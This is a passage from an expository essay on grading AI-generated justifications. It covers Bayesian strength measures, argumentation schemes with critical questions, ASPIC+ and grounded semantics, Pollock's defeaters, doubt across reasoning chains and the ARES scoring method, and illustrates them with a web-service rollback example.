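Godden and Zenker warn against rejecting reasons just because each is insufficient by itself. In their example, a claim has a probability of 17 percent and there are four independent reasons for it, each with a probability of 25 percent if the claim is true and 15 percent if it is false. The first reason raises the claim's probability to about 25 percent, the second raises it to about 36 percent, the third leaves it below 50 percent, and the fourth raises it to about 61 percent. Someone who discarded each reason for failing to make the claim more likely than not would have stayed at 17 percent. AI justifications often list several weak considerations, so a reader who rejects them one by one can end up rejecting a good case. However, the calculation requires the reasons to be independent, so four versions of the same reason would count only once.

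They make a similar point about premises too uncertain to be acceptable, but the numbers in one example are impossible. The premise has a probability of 20 percent, the conclusion has a probability of 30 percent, and the premise is 80 percent probable if the conclusion is true. Both would then be true 24 percent of the time, which is more often than the premise is true at all.

In the web service example, suppose the server clocks are unreliable, so the engineer is only 60 percent sure that the slowdown began within five minutes of the release. The posterior is 0.885 if it did and 0.043 if it did not. Weighting these by 60 and 40 percent gives about 0.55. An engineer who ignored the timing because it was uncertain would have stayed at 0.30 and missed a reason to look at the release first.

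### Two alternatives

Pfeifer objects in *On argument strength* that the measures above can't handle premises like "If Tweety is a bird, then Tweety can fly". All of them need the probability of the conclusion given the combined premises. If the "if" premise expresses a conditional probability (the chance that Tweety can fly given that he is a bird), it can't be joined to other premises with "and". If it is instead read as a conditional in first-order logic, the premises entail the conclusion, so the probability of the conclusion given the premises is 1, however doubtful the premises are. Claim (4), that rolling back a release normally removes a slowdown it caused, raises the same difficulty.

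Pfeifer instead works out the lowest and highest probability that the conclusion could have, given the probabilities of the premises. Suppose that Tweety is a bird with a probability of 0.9 and, if he is a bird, can fly with a probability of 0.8. The probability that he can fly is then at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. There is also a 0.1 chance that he is not a bird, in which case the premises leave open whether he can fly, so the upper limit is 0.82. The strength of the argument combines how narrow this range is with how high it is:

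strength = [1 − (upper − lower)] × (upper + lower) / 2 = 0.90 × 0.77 = 0.69

Pfeifer's formula reflects people's preference for known odds. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which is part of the Ellsberg paradox. The probability of red is exactly one third, while that of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Both have a midpoint of one third, but the formula gives red 0.33 and black 0.11. In an experiment with 60 people, *Modeling the Ellsberg paradox by argument strength* found that the formula predicted their choices in this task and in similar tasks about arguments.

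The formula can give odd results when it combines the range into one number. A conclusion with a probability of exactly 0.40 scores 0.40, while one whose probability lies between 0.50 and 1 scores only 0.375, even though the first is probably false and the second is at least as likely to be true as false. The range itself is more useful than the score. The measure also leaves out the prior, so it doesn't show whether the conclusion was just as probable before the argument.

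Hartmann and Trpin object instead that measuring the rise in probability ignores how well the premises fit together. In one of their examples, heavy snow and icy streets make it 81 percent probable that people will need extra time to get to work. In another, heavy snow and ice-free streets make it equally probable. They prefer to measure how well the premises and the conclusion cohere, on a scale from −1 to 1. One version of this measure gives the first argument 0.98 and the second −0.77.

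The second argument's premises are doubtful, since Hartmann and Trpin's figures put the chance of ice-free streets in heavy snow at only 3 percent. But one can calculate from their figures that each argument's premises raise the probability of the conclusion from about 30 percent to 81 percent. A negative score for the second argument hides this support. When checking a justification, it is clearer to judge the premises and the step separately, because an unlikely premise and a weak step need different repairs.

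Their measure also lowers an argument's score when it includes an irrelevant premise, such as "There are no people on Mars" in the argument that the street is wet because it rained. AI justifications often contain such padding. A reader may reasonably dislike it, but it doesn't make the rain weaker evidence that the street is wet.

### Where the numbers come from

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that someone has to supply the numbers. For the prior in (3), the engineer could count how many past slowdowns were caused by releases. Without records, the engineer could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the result would then depend on how the engineer lists them. Listing "the release" and "something else" gives a prior of one half and a posterior of 95 percent, while listing the release, traffic, hardware and the network gives a prior of one quarter and a posterior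 of 86 percent.

Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody can be neutral about everything at once. They add that people who start with different priors will come to agree if they see enough evidence, unless someone starts at 0 or 1. A single slowdown is not enough evidence for that. But they point out that two people can disagree about the prior and still agree about how strong the evidence is. If two engineers both accept a likelihood ratio of 18, the one who starts at 10 percent ends at 67 percent, and the one who starts at 50 percent ends at 95 percent.

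The hardest part of the likelihood ratio to estimate is usually P(e | ¬h), because it covers every other possible cause. The 5 percent used here would fit a company that makes fourteen evenly spaced releases a day, since the latest release would then be less than five minutes old about 5 percent of the time. For a company that makes one release a day at a random time, the figure would be about 0.35 percent and the likelihood ratio about 260. But if the company always makes its releases just as traffic peaks, other causes might produce this timing 40 percent of the time, which would make the likelihood ratio 2.25 and the posterior 49 percent. So the strength of the step depends heavily on when and how often the company makes releases, which the justification doesn't mention.

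Many arguments involve no statistics, but Hahn and Oaksford argue that probabilities can express degrees of belief, which apply to single events such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy. This is reasonable for someone weighing their own beliefs, but a grade given to an AI system's argument will partly reflect the grader's beliefs, so two careful graders can score the same text differently. Graders should write down the numbers they used so that others can see whether a disagreement is about the argument or about the world. Even without numbers, a grader can ask whether the premises would be more likely if the conclusion were true than if it were false. The soup shortage fails this test because it would be no more likely on a day when the release was at fault than on a day when it wasn't.

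Critics also complain that giving precise numbers implies knowledge nobody has. Hahn and Oaksford respond that a probability, like a length, needs only as much precision as the task requires. They suggest that five values could be enough in some contexts: 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to phrases from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". For the web service, the nearest values would be a prior of 0.25 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a posterior of 0.75, or "likely". This verdict is reasonable, but rounding 0.05 up to 0.1 halves the likelihood ratio. A coarse scale works worst for very small probabilities, which the strongest evidence tends to involve.

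### Choosing a measure and reporting a range

The choice of measure should depend on the question. Someone deciding whether to act on a conclusion needs the posterior. Someone grading the step should use the likelihood ratio, because it separates what the premises contribute from what the reader already believed. Z is useful if the grade needs a maximum value, but it depends on the prior. The difference measure is useful for calculating the evidence's practical value. For example, a rise of 0.585 in the chance of avoiding an hour's downtime is worth about 35 minutes. The ratio measure is a poor choice here because of how it treats irrelevant additions.

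The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is better for combining or averaging grades. Scores for independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying, and evidence against the conclusion has a negative score. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, concludes that this is the only good candidate for a measure on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as they do on a thermometer. The likelihood ratio for (3) is 18, which gives a score of 2.89 using the natural logarithm. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, uses a similar scale to explain medical conclusions. An argument from an abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis to lung cancer scores 2.98, and the verbal explanation calls both of its steps "strong".

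When the inputs are uncertain, the engineer should try a range for each of them. Suppose that the prior could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, the chance of this timing if the release was the cause from 0.80 to 0.95, and the chance of it otherwise from 0.02 to 0.10. The table shows what happens to the posterior when one input varies and the others keep their original values:

| Input | Range tried | Posterior |
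|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 to 0.40 | 82 to 92 percent |
| Chance of this timing if the release was the cause | 0.80 to 0.95 | 87 to 89 percent |
| Chance of this timing if it was not | 0.02 to 0.10 | 95 to 79 percent |

If all three vary at once, the likelihood ratio ranges from 8 to about 48 and the posterior from 67 to 97 percent. The engineer could report that the timing raises the probability that the release was the cause from 20–40 percent to 67–97 percent, and that the largest uncertainty is how often other slowdowns happen to follow a release. Every value in that range justifies the word "probably" in (3). If the engineer needed to be 90 percent sure, perhaps because a rollback would lose customers' data, the range would not show whether the evidence was strong enough, and the most useful next step would be to check the release schedule.

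## Finding defeaters and deciding whether they succeed

Checking the release schedule is a search for a defeater. The engineer knew to look there because the calculation had shown how much the schedule mattered. Most readers of a justification have no such calculation, so they need another way to find where that kind of argument tends to fail.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common type of defeasible argument. Each scheme comes with critical questions about the usual weaknesses of that type. The philosopher Douglas Walton did much to develop the modern list of schemes. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) uses expert testimony to show why schemes are needed. Courts depend on experts for ballistics and DNA evidence, so condemning every argument from expert opinion as a fallacy is no use. The problem is to tell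 whether a particular argument is strong, weak or fallacious.

The scheme for expert opinion runs as follows:

Premise: E is an expert in the field that claim A belongs to.

Premise: E asserts A.

Conclusion: A is true.

Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, adapt six critical questions for it from Walton's work:

- How credible is E as a source?
- Is E an authority in the field that A belongs to?
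- What exactly did E assert?
- Is E personally reliable and trustworthy?
- Is A consistent with what other experts claim?
- Does E have evidence for A?

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates the scheme with someone who skips sunscreen because a Dr. Smith said it was unnecessary in May. Two questions to ask are whether Dr. Smith knows about skin care and exactly what he said. The second question is especially useful when an AI system cites an authority, because the system may have misquoted the source or invented it.

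The scheme for cause to effect is:

Premise: Generally, if A occurs, then B occurs.

Premise: In this case, A occurs.

Conclusion: In this case, B occurs.

*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) gives two critical questions for an argument from a 2016 US election debate, that Americans are losing their jobs because people are pouring into the country. The first is how strong the generalisation is that people coming into the country leads to Americans losing jobs. The second is whether other factors in this case could interfere with that effect. Favero and colleagues add a third question, whether the causal link rests on correlation alone.

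The step to (5), that a rollback will probably restore speed, fits this scheme. Asking about interfering factors leads to the exception described earlier, in which the release changed the database so that the previous version can no longer read it.

Claim (3) goes in the opposite direction, from an effect to its cause. It fits a different scheme, argument from sign, which infers a condition from something observable that suggests it. Favero and colleagues list three questions for this scheme. Does the sign reliably indicate the conclusion? Could the sign be present even if the conclusion is false? Could something else explain the sign?

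The boundary between these schemes is unclear. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a critique of Walton's system, points out that argument from sign looks like causal reasoning. This matters less when checking a justification than when building a theory, because a checker who is unsure which scheme applies can ask both sets of questions.

### Asking the questions and assigning the burden

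The procedure has four parts: name the scheme, put each critical question in terms of the case, record whether the justification contains an answer, and decide who has to supply any answer that is missing. For (3), the record might look like this:

| Question | What the justification offers | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the release and the slowdown happen at the stated times? | Two times, without a source | Release and performance logs |
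| Is a slowdown soon after a release a reliable sign that the release caused it? | Nothing | Records of past slowdowns |
| Could this timing occur without a faulty release? | Nothing | The release schedule |
| Does anything else explain the slowdown? | Nothing | Traffic, disk and network logs |

The question about the times is not on the list for argument from sign, but an argument can also fail because a premise is false. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty treat critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. Some point to attacks on a premise, others to undercutting or rebutting defeaters. Here the questions about reliability and coincidence point to undercutting defeaters, and the question about other explanations points mostly to rebutting ones.

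Deciding which side has to give reasons is harder. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) describes the standard account, in which an argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give a reason. Asking a critical question cancels the presumption, and the arguer then has to respond. The philosopher Robert Pinto objected that critical questions do not always shift the burden. He seems to be right, because otherwise a critic could block any expert's testimony by asking "Might the expert be biased?" without any evidence of bias.

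J. Anthony Blair, quoted by Godden and Walton, argues that someone who accepts the evidence but rejects a well-supported conclusion, without pointing to any exception, is assuming an exception for which there is no evidence. This suggests that an AI system should answer questions about things that often go wrong with the type of argument it uses, while a critic who suspects an unusual exception should bring some evidence for it. Coincidences and rival causes are common, so the system that wrote (3) should have dealt with them. A critic who suspects that someone tampered with the server clocks should say why. If a mistake would have serious consequences, it makes sense to investigate unusual exceptions too.

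An unanswered question doesn't show that (3) is false, but the engineer could read "probably" as "possibly" until someone checks the schedule.

In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose that AI agents store a record that includes critical questions, defeaters and the burden of proof. An agent could not save a memory or approve a plan without one. They have not yet tested whether the records improve decisions.

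### An undercutter and a rebutter for the same claim

Suppose the engineer finds that releases always go live at the daily traffic peak, and that the company's records put the chance of this timing without a faulty release at 80 percent, instead of the 5 or 40 percent tried earlier. Out of 1,000 slowdowns, releases still cause 300, of which 270 have this timing. But 560 of the other 700 now have it too:

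P(h | e) = 0.90 × 0.30 / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.83 = 0.325

The posterior falls from 0.885 to 0.325, slightly above the prior of 0.30. The schedule is an undercutting defeater because it leaves the engineer about as confident as they were before they knew about the timing, but gives them no reason to think that the release was harmless.

Suppose instead that the schedule is normal but the log shows a disk failure at 14:04. This is a rebutting defeater, because a failing disk is a reason to believe that something other than the release caused the slowdown. Suppose a disk fails shortly before 20 percent of slowdowns with other causes, but shortly before only 0.5 percent of slowdowns caused by releases. The disk failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.005 / 0.20, or 1/40. If the disk failure is independent of the timing given the cause, the odds that the release caused the slowdown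 fall from 54:7 to 54:280.

| What the engineer knows | Probability that the release was the cause |
|---|---|
| Only how often releases cause slowdowns | 30 percent |
| The timing | 88.5 percent |
| The timing and the peak-hour schedule | 32.5 percent |
| The timing and the disk failure | 16 percent |
| The timing, the schedule and the disk failure | 1 percent |

The two kinds of defeater call for different responses. Other evidence against the release, such as an error message naming the new code, could outweigh the disk failure. It could also make up for the loss of the timing as evidence, but neither it nor more precise clock readings would repair the argument from timing. To repair it, the engineer would have to show that the schedule does not have the effect it seems to have.

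### Deciding which arguments stand

A defeater is the conclusion of an argument, and that argument can have defeaters of its own. Modgil and Prakken give an example in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. We believe that John was in London one morning because we saw him in Holland Park. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Then we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning, and that Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a reason to lie, so his testimony no longer counts against what we saw.

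ASPIC+ is a framework for representing such disputes. It builds arguments from premises and rules. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only support them. One argument can attack another at an uncertain premise, at the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or at the application of that rule. No argument can attack the application of a strict rule, because anyone who accepts the rule's premises must accept its conclusion.

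To decide which arguments survive, ASPIC+ uses a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's theory ignores what the arguments are about and considers only which arguments defeat which. There are several versions, called semantics, and the most cautious is the grounded semantics. One can apply it by labelling the arguments:

1. Label an argument "in" if nothing defeats it, or if every argument that defeats it is "out".
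2. Label an argument "out" if an argument that is "in" defeats it.
3. Repeat until no more labels follow, then label everything that remains "undecided".

Take three arguments about the web service:

A: The slowdown began five minutes after the release, so the release caused it.

B: The schedule on the company's internal website puts every release at the traffic peak, so the timing is not good evidence about the cause.

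C: A new schedule replaced that one last month, so the website does not show when releases happen now.

If A is the only argument, it is in. When the engineer finds B, B is in because nothing defeats it, and A is out because B defeats it. When the engineer then finds C, C is in because nothing defeats it, B is out because C defeats it, and A is in again because its only defeater is out. This is called reinstatement. A is reinstated even though the engineer has found no new evidence that the release was at fault.

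Dung's definition gives the same result. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if the set contains a defeater for everything that defeats it. Starting from the empty set, only C is acceptable. Once C is in the set, A is acceptable too, because C defeats B. Nothing further is acceptable relative to the set containing A and C, so that set is the grounded extension, the set of arguments that the grounded semantics accepts.

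Reinstatement restores A to its earlier strength at best. If the new schedule spreads releases evenly through the day, the 5 percent figure applies again and the posterior returns to 0.885. If it moves only some of them away from the peak, B is wrong as stated, but a milder version of B is right and the posterior should fall somewhere in between. The labels don't show how much of A's strength returns, so the engineer should recalculate the posterior after settling which arguments stand.

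Call the argument from the disk failure D. A and D attack each other because their conclusions are incompatible. If neither is stronger, neither can be labelled "in" before the other is labelled "out", so the grounded semantics leaves both undecided. The preferred semantics instead assigns as many "in" labels as it can, which produces two labellings, one with A "in" and D "out", and one with the reverse. ASPIC+ can break the tie by ranking the arguments, because an attack counts as a defeat only if its target is not stronger than the attacker. With the figures above, D is stronger, so D is "in" and A is "out".

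The choice of semantics can matter when several witnesses, or several AI models, question one another's reliability. In an example from Prakken and Horty, Albert and Bob call each other unreliable. Albert also says that a suspect hit the victim, and Donald says that the suspect did not. In the mid-1990s, Pollock accepted only what is undefeated in every maximal labelling (Koons 2021, *John Pollock's System*). Under that rule, we accept neither Albert's account nor Donald's. But if Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable and Carole calls Albert unreliable, we accept Donald's account under the same rule, although nothing about Donald has changed. Pollock came to regard this as a flaw. Grounded semantics leaves both accounts undecided in both cases, which is the safer result for someone checking a justification.

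### When two rules for strength disagree

Ranking whole arguments requires a way to combine the strengths of their parts. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines two ways to do this. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and uncertain premises in the two arguments, while the last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules each one uses.

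They can give opposite verdicts. Suppose the engineer is certain of the premises and has two arguments about whether to roll back. The first goes from the timing to the release as the cause, and from there to the conclusion that a rollback will restore speed. The second goes directly from the fact that the release changed the database to the conclusion that a rollback will not restore speed. The engineer ranks the three rules from least to most reliable:

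1. If a slowdown soon follows a release, the release caused it.
2. If a release changed the database, rolling it back will not restore speed.
3. If a release caused a slowdown, rolling it back will restore speed.

Under the weakest-link rule, the argument for the rollback is only as strong as rule 1, so it loses to the argument from rule 2. The last-link rule compares rule 3 with rule 2, and the argument for the rollback wins.

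This uses the paper's Elitist comparison, in which an argument is weaker if one of its rules ranks below every rule in the other argument. The paper also offers a Democratic comparison, in which an argument is weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other. Under the Democratic comparison, even the weakest-link principle favours the rollback, because rule 2 ranks below rule 3. Anyone who reports a verdict from ASPIC+ should therefore state which comparison and which link principle they used. TOAST, an online tool for ASPIC+, lets users choose between last link and weakest link.

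Chen and colleagues (2023) report Modgil and Prakken's view that the weakest-link rule suits questions of fact and the last-link rule suits questions about norms. That seems right for the rollback. If the timing is poor evidence that the release was at fault, rule 3 may not apply, however reliable it is. But when two regulations conflict, it can be reasonable to let the more important one prevail even if showing that it applies depends on uncertain inference.

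### Pollock's degrees of justification

With rankings of this kind, a weaker attack on a conclusion has no effect. Pollock once defended this idea but gave it up in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). He still held that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step. But he now proposed that if an argument of strength x supports a conclusion and an argument of strength y opposes it, the conclusion's degree of justification is x − y, or zero if y is at least as great as x.

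His main evidence comes from lotteries. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, and ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning while the other nine share the rest equally. We can reasonably conclude that ticket 1 will lose. We could also argue that it will win, because each of the others will probably lose and some ticket must win. But that argument is much weaker, since each of the other tickets has only an 89 percent chance of losing. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, ticket 1 could still have a one-in-a-million chance of winning while each of the others has a 99.99 percent chance of losing. (Pollock's own figure for the others is slightly higher, but then all the tickets' chances of winning would add up to only 11 percent.) The opposing argument is now nearly as strong as the original, and Pollock thought this should make us less confident that ticket 1 will lose.

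This conclusion is doubtful, because ticket 1 has the same chance of winning in both lotteries. Someone offered a bet on it would have no reason to treat the two lotteries differently. Pollock rejected probability as a measure of justification, partly because 100 independent premises that are each 99 percent probable have only a 37 percent chance of all being true. Yet an engineer designing a bridge will rely on 100 measurements. But the engineer may be confident because a bridge with a good safety margin can tolerate several slightly wrong measurements. Prakken and Horty report another of Pollock's arguments, which is harder to answer. Probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it can't explain why people had better reason to believe Fermat's conjecture after Andrew Wiles proved it.

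Subtraction does make sense on a logarithmic scale. The timing scored 2.89 in favour of the release, and the disk failure scores 3.69 against it, which leaves 0.80 against. Independent arguments for the same conclusion also add up on that scale, although Pollock denied this. He pointed out that in a community where people confirm each other's statements only when they are lying, a second witness makes a report less credible. His example is a good reason to check whether the witnesses are independent, but it doesn't show that independent reasons never add up.

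### How well models ask critical questions

Schemes would be more useful if a model could apply them automatically. In a 2024 study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two small language models write 495 questions about 21 passages from political debates. Only 28 percent of the questions were relevant to the passage and could weaken one of its arguments. The others included questions about claims the speaker had not made and questions so general that they would suit any argument.

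The 2025 benchmark by Calvo Figueras and Agerri is much larger, with 220 texts and nearly 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. Eleven models then wrote three questions for each text in a test set. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about 57 percent useful questions. The scoring probably underestimates the models, because it matches each new question to the labelled ones and counts unmatched questions as not useful. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

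Models were much worse at judging questions. When they labelled questions directly, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators reached 0.54 with each other.

Favero and colleagues, who won a 2025 shared task on the same data, had similar trouble. They used one model to write eight questions and another to choose the best three. In tests before the competition, 59 percent of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 56 percent for a random choice. A perfect selector would have reached 94 percent, so the first model nearly always wrote enough useful questions, but the second often failed to recognise them. This suggests asking a model for many questions and letting a person choose among them.

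Schemes helped most when combined with free questioning. When the first model wrote one set of questions with the schemes and one without, 62 percent of the final selection was useful, compared with 57 or 58 percent for either method alone. The three systems the team entered scored between 36 and 50 percent under automatic marking. The best entry rose to 67.6 percent after people marked the unmatched questions, so automatic marking can substantially underestimate how many questions are useful.

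These studies measure whether a question could expose a weakness, but they don't establish whether the weakness exists. For example, "Could this timing occur without a faulty release?" is a useful question whatever the schedule turns out to be.

### How well models answer them

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well models defend their own arguments against critical questions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. A model judge identified the main argumentation scheme in each response and rewrote that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. The original model then answered them, and two model judges scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient, as well as scoring the defence as a whole.

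Defences failed on at least one criterion in 18 percent of the scored cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 produced most of these failures, failing in 55 percent and 51 percent of their cases respectively. The other models failed in 1 to 13 percent of theirs. Some of Llama's failures came from formatting problems that affected what the judges saw. The two judges agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, but they would have agreed about 70 percent of the time if each had flagged 18 percent of the defences at random.

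Most failures were due to insufficient support, and almost none to irrelevance. The weaker defences used more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2 percent of cases. More often, they narrowed a claim after a question challenged it.

A low score for such a response can be a mistake. If the engineer asks about the release schedule and the system replies that the release is now only a possible cause, the system is reasoning well. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish justified qualifications from evasive ones, and suggest that telling them apart requires a setting where the people affected can accept or reject a concession. For factual questions, an evaluator can often check whether the new information weakens the conclusion.

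They also scored the reasoning that models wrote before their answers, where it or a summary was available. Models defended this reasoning slightly better than the justifications they gave afterwards. Each model whose reasoning could be examined used a different main scheme in the two texts for at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Someone who questions only the final justification may therefore be testing an argument that played little part in the model's earlier reasoning.

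A model's ability to answer objections well is not evidence that its answers are true. Asked whether the timing could be a coincidence, a model might reply confidently that the company spreads its releases evenly through the day. That reply is relevant and, if true, would be enough to answer the objection, but the engineer would still have to check the release schedule.

### Why no search shows that every defeater has been found

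Godden and Walton argue that an argument must pass every critical question for its scheme, but that passing them all is not enough. The questions cover only the common ways such an argument fails. The 2024 study by Calvo Figueras and Agerri supports this. Only a quarter of the valid questions the models generated matched one on Walton's lists. About 16 percent asked for a clearer definition of a term, which none of the standard questions do.

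A longer list would help, but no list can be complete, because any fact might turn out to be relevant to a defeasible argument. A defeater can even come from information the engineer already has. Prakken and Horty explain that Pollock's system can withdraw a conclusion without any new facts, when further computation produces an argument that defeats it.

As with the drug tests discussed earlier, a search that finds no defeater is stronger evidence that none exists the more likely it was to find one if it did. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that (3) has a serious defeater, and the engineer's search would find an existing defeater 80 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a defeater exists falls to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 percent. If a second, independent search with the same success rate also found nothing, the chance would fall to under 2 percent. But if the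 second search would miss the same defeaters as the first, the chance stays at about 8 percent, and asking the same model again is likely to be closer to this case.

It is hard to know what share of the defeaters a search has found, but comparing two searches gives an estimate. If one reviewer finds ten defeaters and another finds eight, with five in common, the second has found half of the first one's list. If the second reviewer also found about half of all defeaters, there are about sixteen in total. The two reviewers have found thirteen between them, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious defeaters and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is usually higher.

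The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers can test a safety case by listing possible defeaters for each claim and trying to rule them out. If the claim is that a hospital pump will sound an alarm when its line is blocked, the list might include a flat battery and a faulty sensor, and a language model could suggest more. Ruling out every item is a good reason for confidence only if the list covers the serious possibilities. Adding trivial defeaters doesn't make the pump safer, so reviewers should judge each suggestion by whether it would matter if true and whether it adds a kind of failure they had missed.

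How long to keep looking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a rollback takes two minutes and is easy to reverse, the engineer can check the schedule and the disk log and then try it. If it would delete customers' data, the traffic and network logs are worth checking first. Either way, the engineer should write down which questions they checked and which they left open, so the next person knows where to start if the rollback fails.

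## Scoring a chain of uncertain steps

Whether to roll back depends on claim (5), that rolling back will probably restore speed. That claim depends on both the step from the timing to the release and the step from the release to the remedy, so doubt about either step is also a reason to doubt the claim. A longer justification has more steps that could be wrong, and its conclusion can be little better than a guess even if every step looks safe.

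### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a justification has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten steps are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if any error would come from a single misunderstanding that spoils all ten steps. If no two errors can occur together, the chances of error add up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, which leaves a 0.50 probability that every step is right.

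The floor of 0.50 follows from a theorem that Suppes first proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where uncertainty is 1 minus probability. Here the premises are "step 1 is right", "step 2 is right" and so on, and the conclusion is that every step is right.

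Independence matters only if 0.95 is each step's overall chance of being right. If it is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, multiplying gives the whole chain's chance of being right, 0.60, without assuming independence. Someone rating a chain should therefore ask how strong each step would be if everything before it were correct.

Adding up the uncertainties of the premises can be too pessimistic. Suppose the engineer concludes that the release went live at 14:00 and that at least one of two traffic monitors was working. The premises are that the release went live at 14:00 (uncertainty 1/11), that the first monitor was working (2/11), that the second monitor was working (2/11), and that the canteen was short of soup (4/11). The uncertainties add up to 9/11, so the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 2/11. A refined version of the theorem leaves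 out the soup shortage, which is irrelevant to the conclusion, and gives each monitor half weight, because either would be enough. The sum is then 3/11 and the guaranteed probability is 8/11. An evaluator who multiplied the ratings of every sentence would wrongly penalise a justification for padding, or for giving a second reason for the same claim.

Under other scoring rules, doubt doesn't accumulate across steps at all. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the weakest step's score with the geometric mean of all the step scores, which for ten steps is the tenth root of their product. The table compares this rule, with the two parts weighted equally, to three simpler ones.

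| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | A hundred steps at 0.95 | Nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Weakest step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Geometric mean and weakest step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

One fatal step lowers the score much more under the combined rule than under an average, so the rule is useful for finding bad reasoning. But it gives a chain of ten steps the same score as a chain of a hundred equally strong steps, so the score doesn't show how probable the conclusion is.

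### How probable it is that the rollback works

Even the product isn't quite the probability of the conclusion, because a conclusion can be true when a step towards it is wrong. Suppose a rollback restores speed 95 percent of the time if the release caused the slowdown. If something else caused it, a rollback still helps 10 percent of the time, perhaps because it restarts the servers. With the posterior of 0.885 for claim (3), the probability of (5) is

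0.885 × 0.95 + 0.115 × 0.10 = 0.852

Multiplying the two steps would give 0.841, which leaves out the cases where the conclusion is true even though the release was not at fault. The omission makes little difference here because the release is probably at fault. If the engineer also knew about the disk failure, the release would have only a 16 percent chance of being the cause. The product would then be 0.15, while the full calculation gives 0.24.

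### Why rules with exceptions do not simply chain

Penguins are birds, and birds normally fly, but penguins do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses this example to show how a conclusion can fail even though each rule is acceptable. If 95 percent of birds fly, multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives a penguin a 95 percent chance of flying. This is a mistake because the figure applies to a bird about which we know nothing else. Under the specificity principle, the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds because penguins are the narrower class.

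The order of certain and uncertain steps also matters, as the psychologist Marilyn Ford pointed out. Suppose 95 percent of last night's alerts came from the database server, and every alert from that server is in the log. Then at least 95 percent of the alerts are in the log. But when the certain step comes first, the guaranteed minimum can be zero. If all penguins are birds and 95 percent of birds fly, it is possible that no penguin flies.

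For the web service, the 95 percent used to calculate (5) applies to slowdowns caused by releases in general. If this release changed the database, the engineer needs the figure for slowdowns caused by releases that change the database. If that figure is 5 percent, (5) is very probably false, however strong the step to (3) is.

It is less clear how far an exception should spread, for example whether we should still infer that penguins have wings once we know they cannot fly. According to the same entry, Robert Koons proposed looking at causal relations between the properties. By that test, the database change is a reason to doubt that last week's backup will work with the new version, but not a reason to doubt that the release appears in the release log.

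### How ARES scores a chain

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, developed a method called ARES that tries to stop early errors from contaminating later judgements. It needs an entailment model, which takes some premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. For example, if Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting, the model might return 0.85 for "Sarah is going for an evening run". ARES then works as follows:

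1. Separate the base claims, which the context supplies, from the derived claims, which the AI system infers. Give each base claim a prior probability.
2. Keep or drop each base claim at random, according to its prior.
3. Ask the entailment model how strongly the kept claims support the first derived claim, and record the answer.
4. Keep that derived claim with a probability equal to the answer, and go on to the next one in the same way.
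5. Run the whole procedure many times and average the recorded answers for each derived claim.

In symbols, the score that ARES estimates for derived claim k is

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(C(α), Cₖ)

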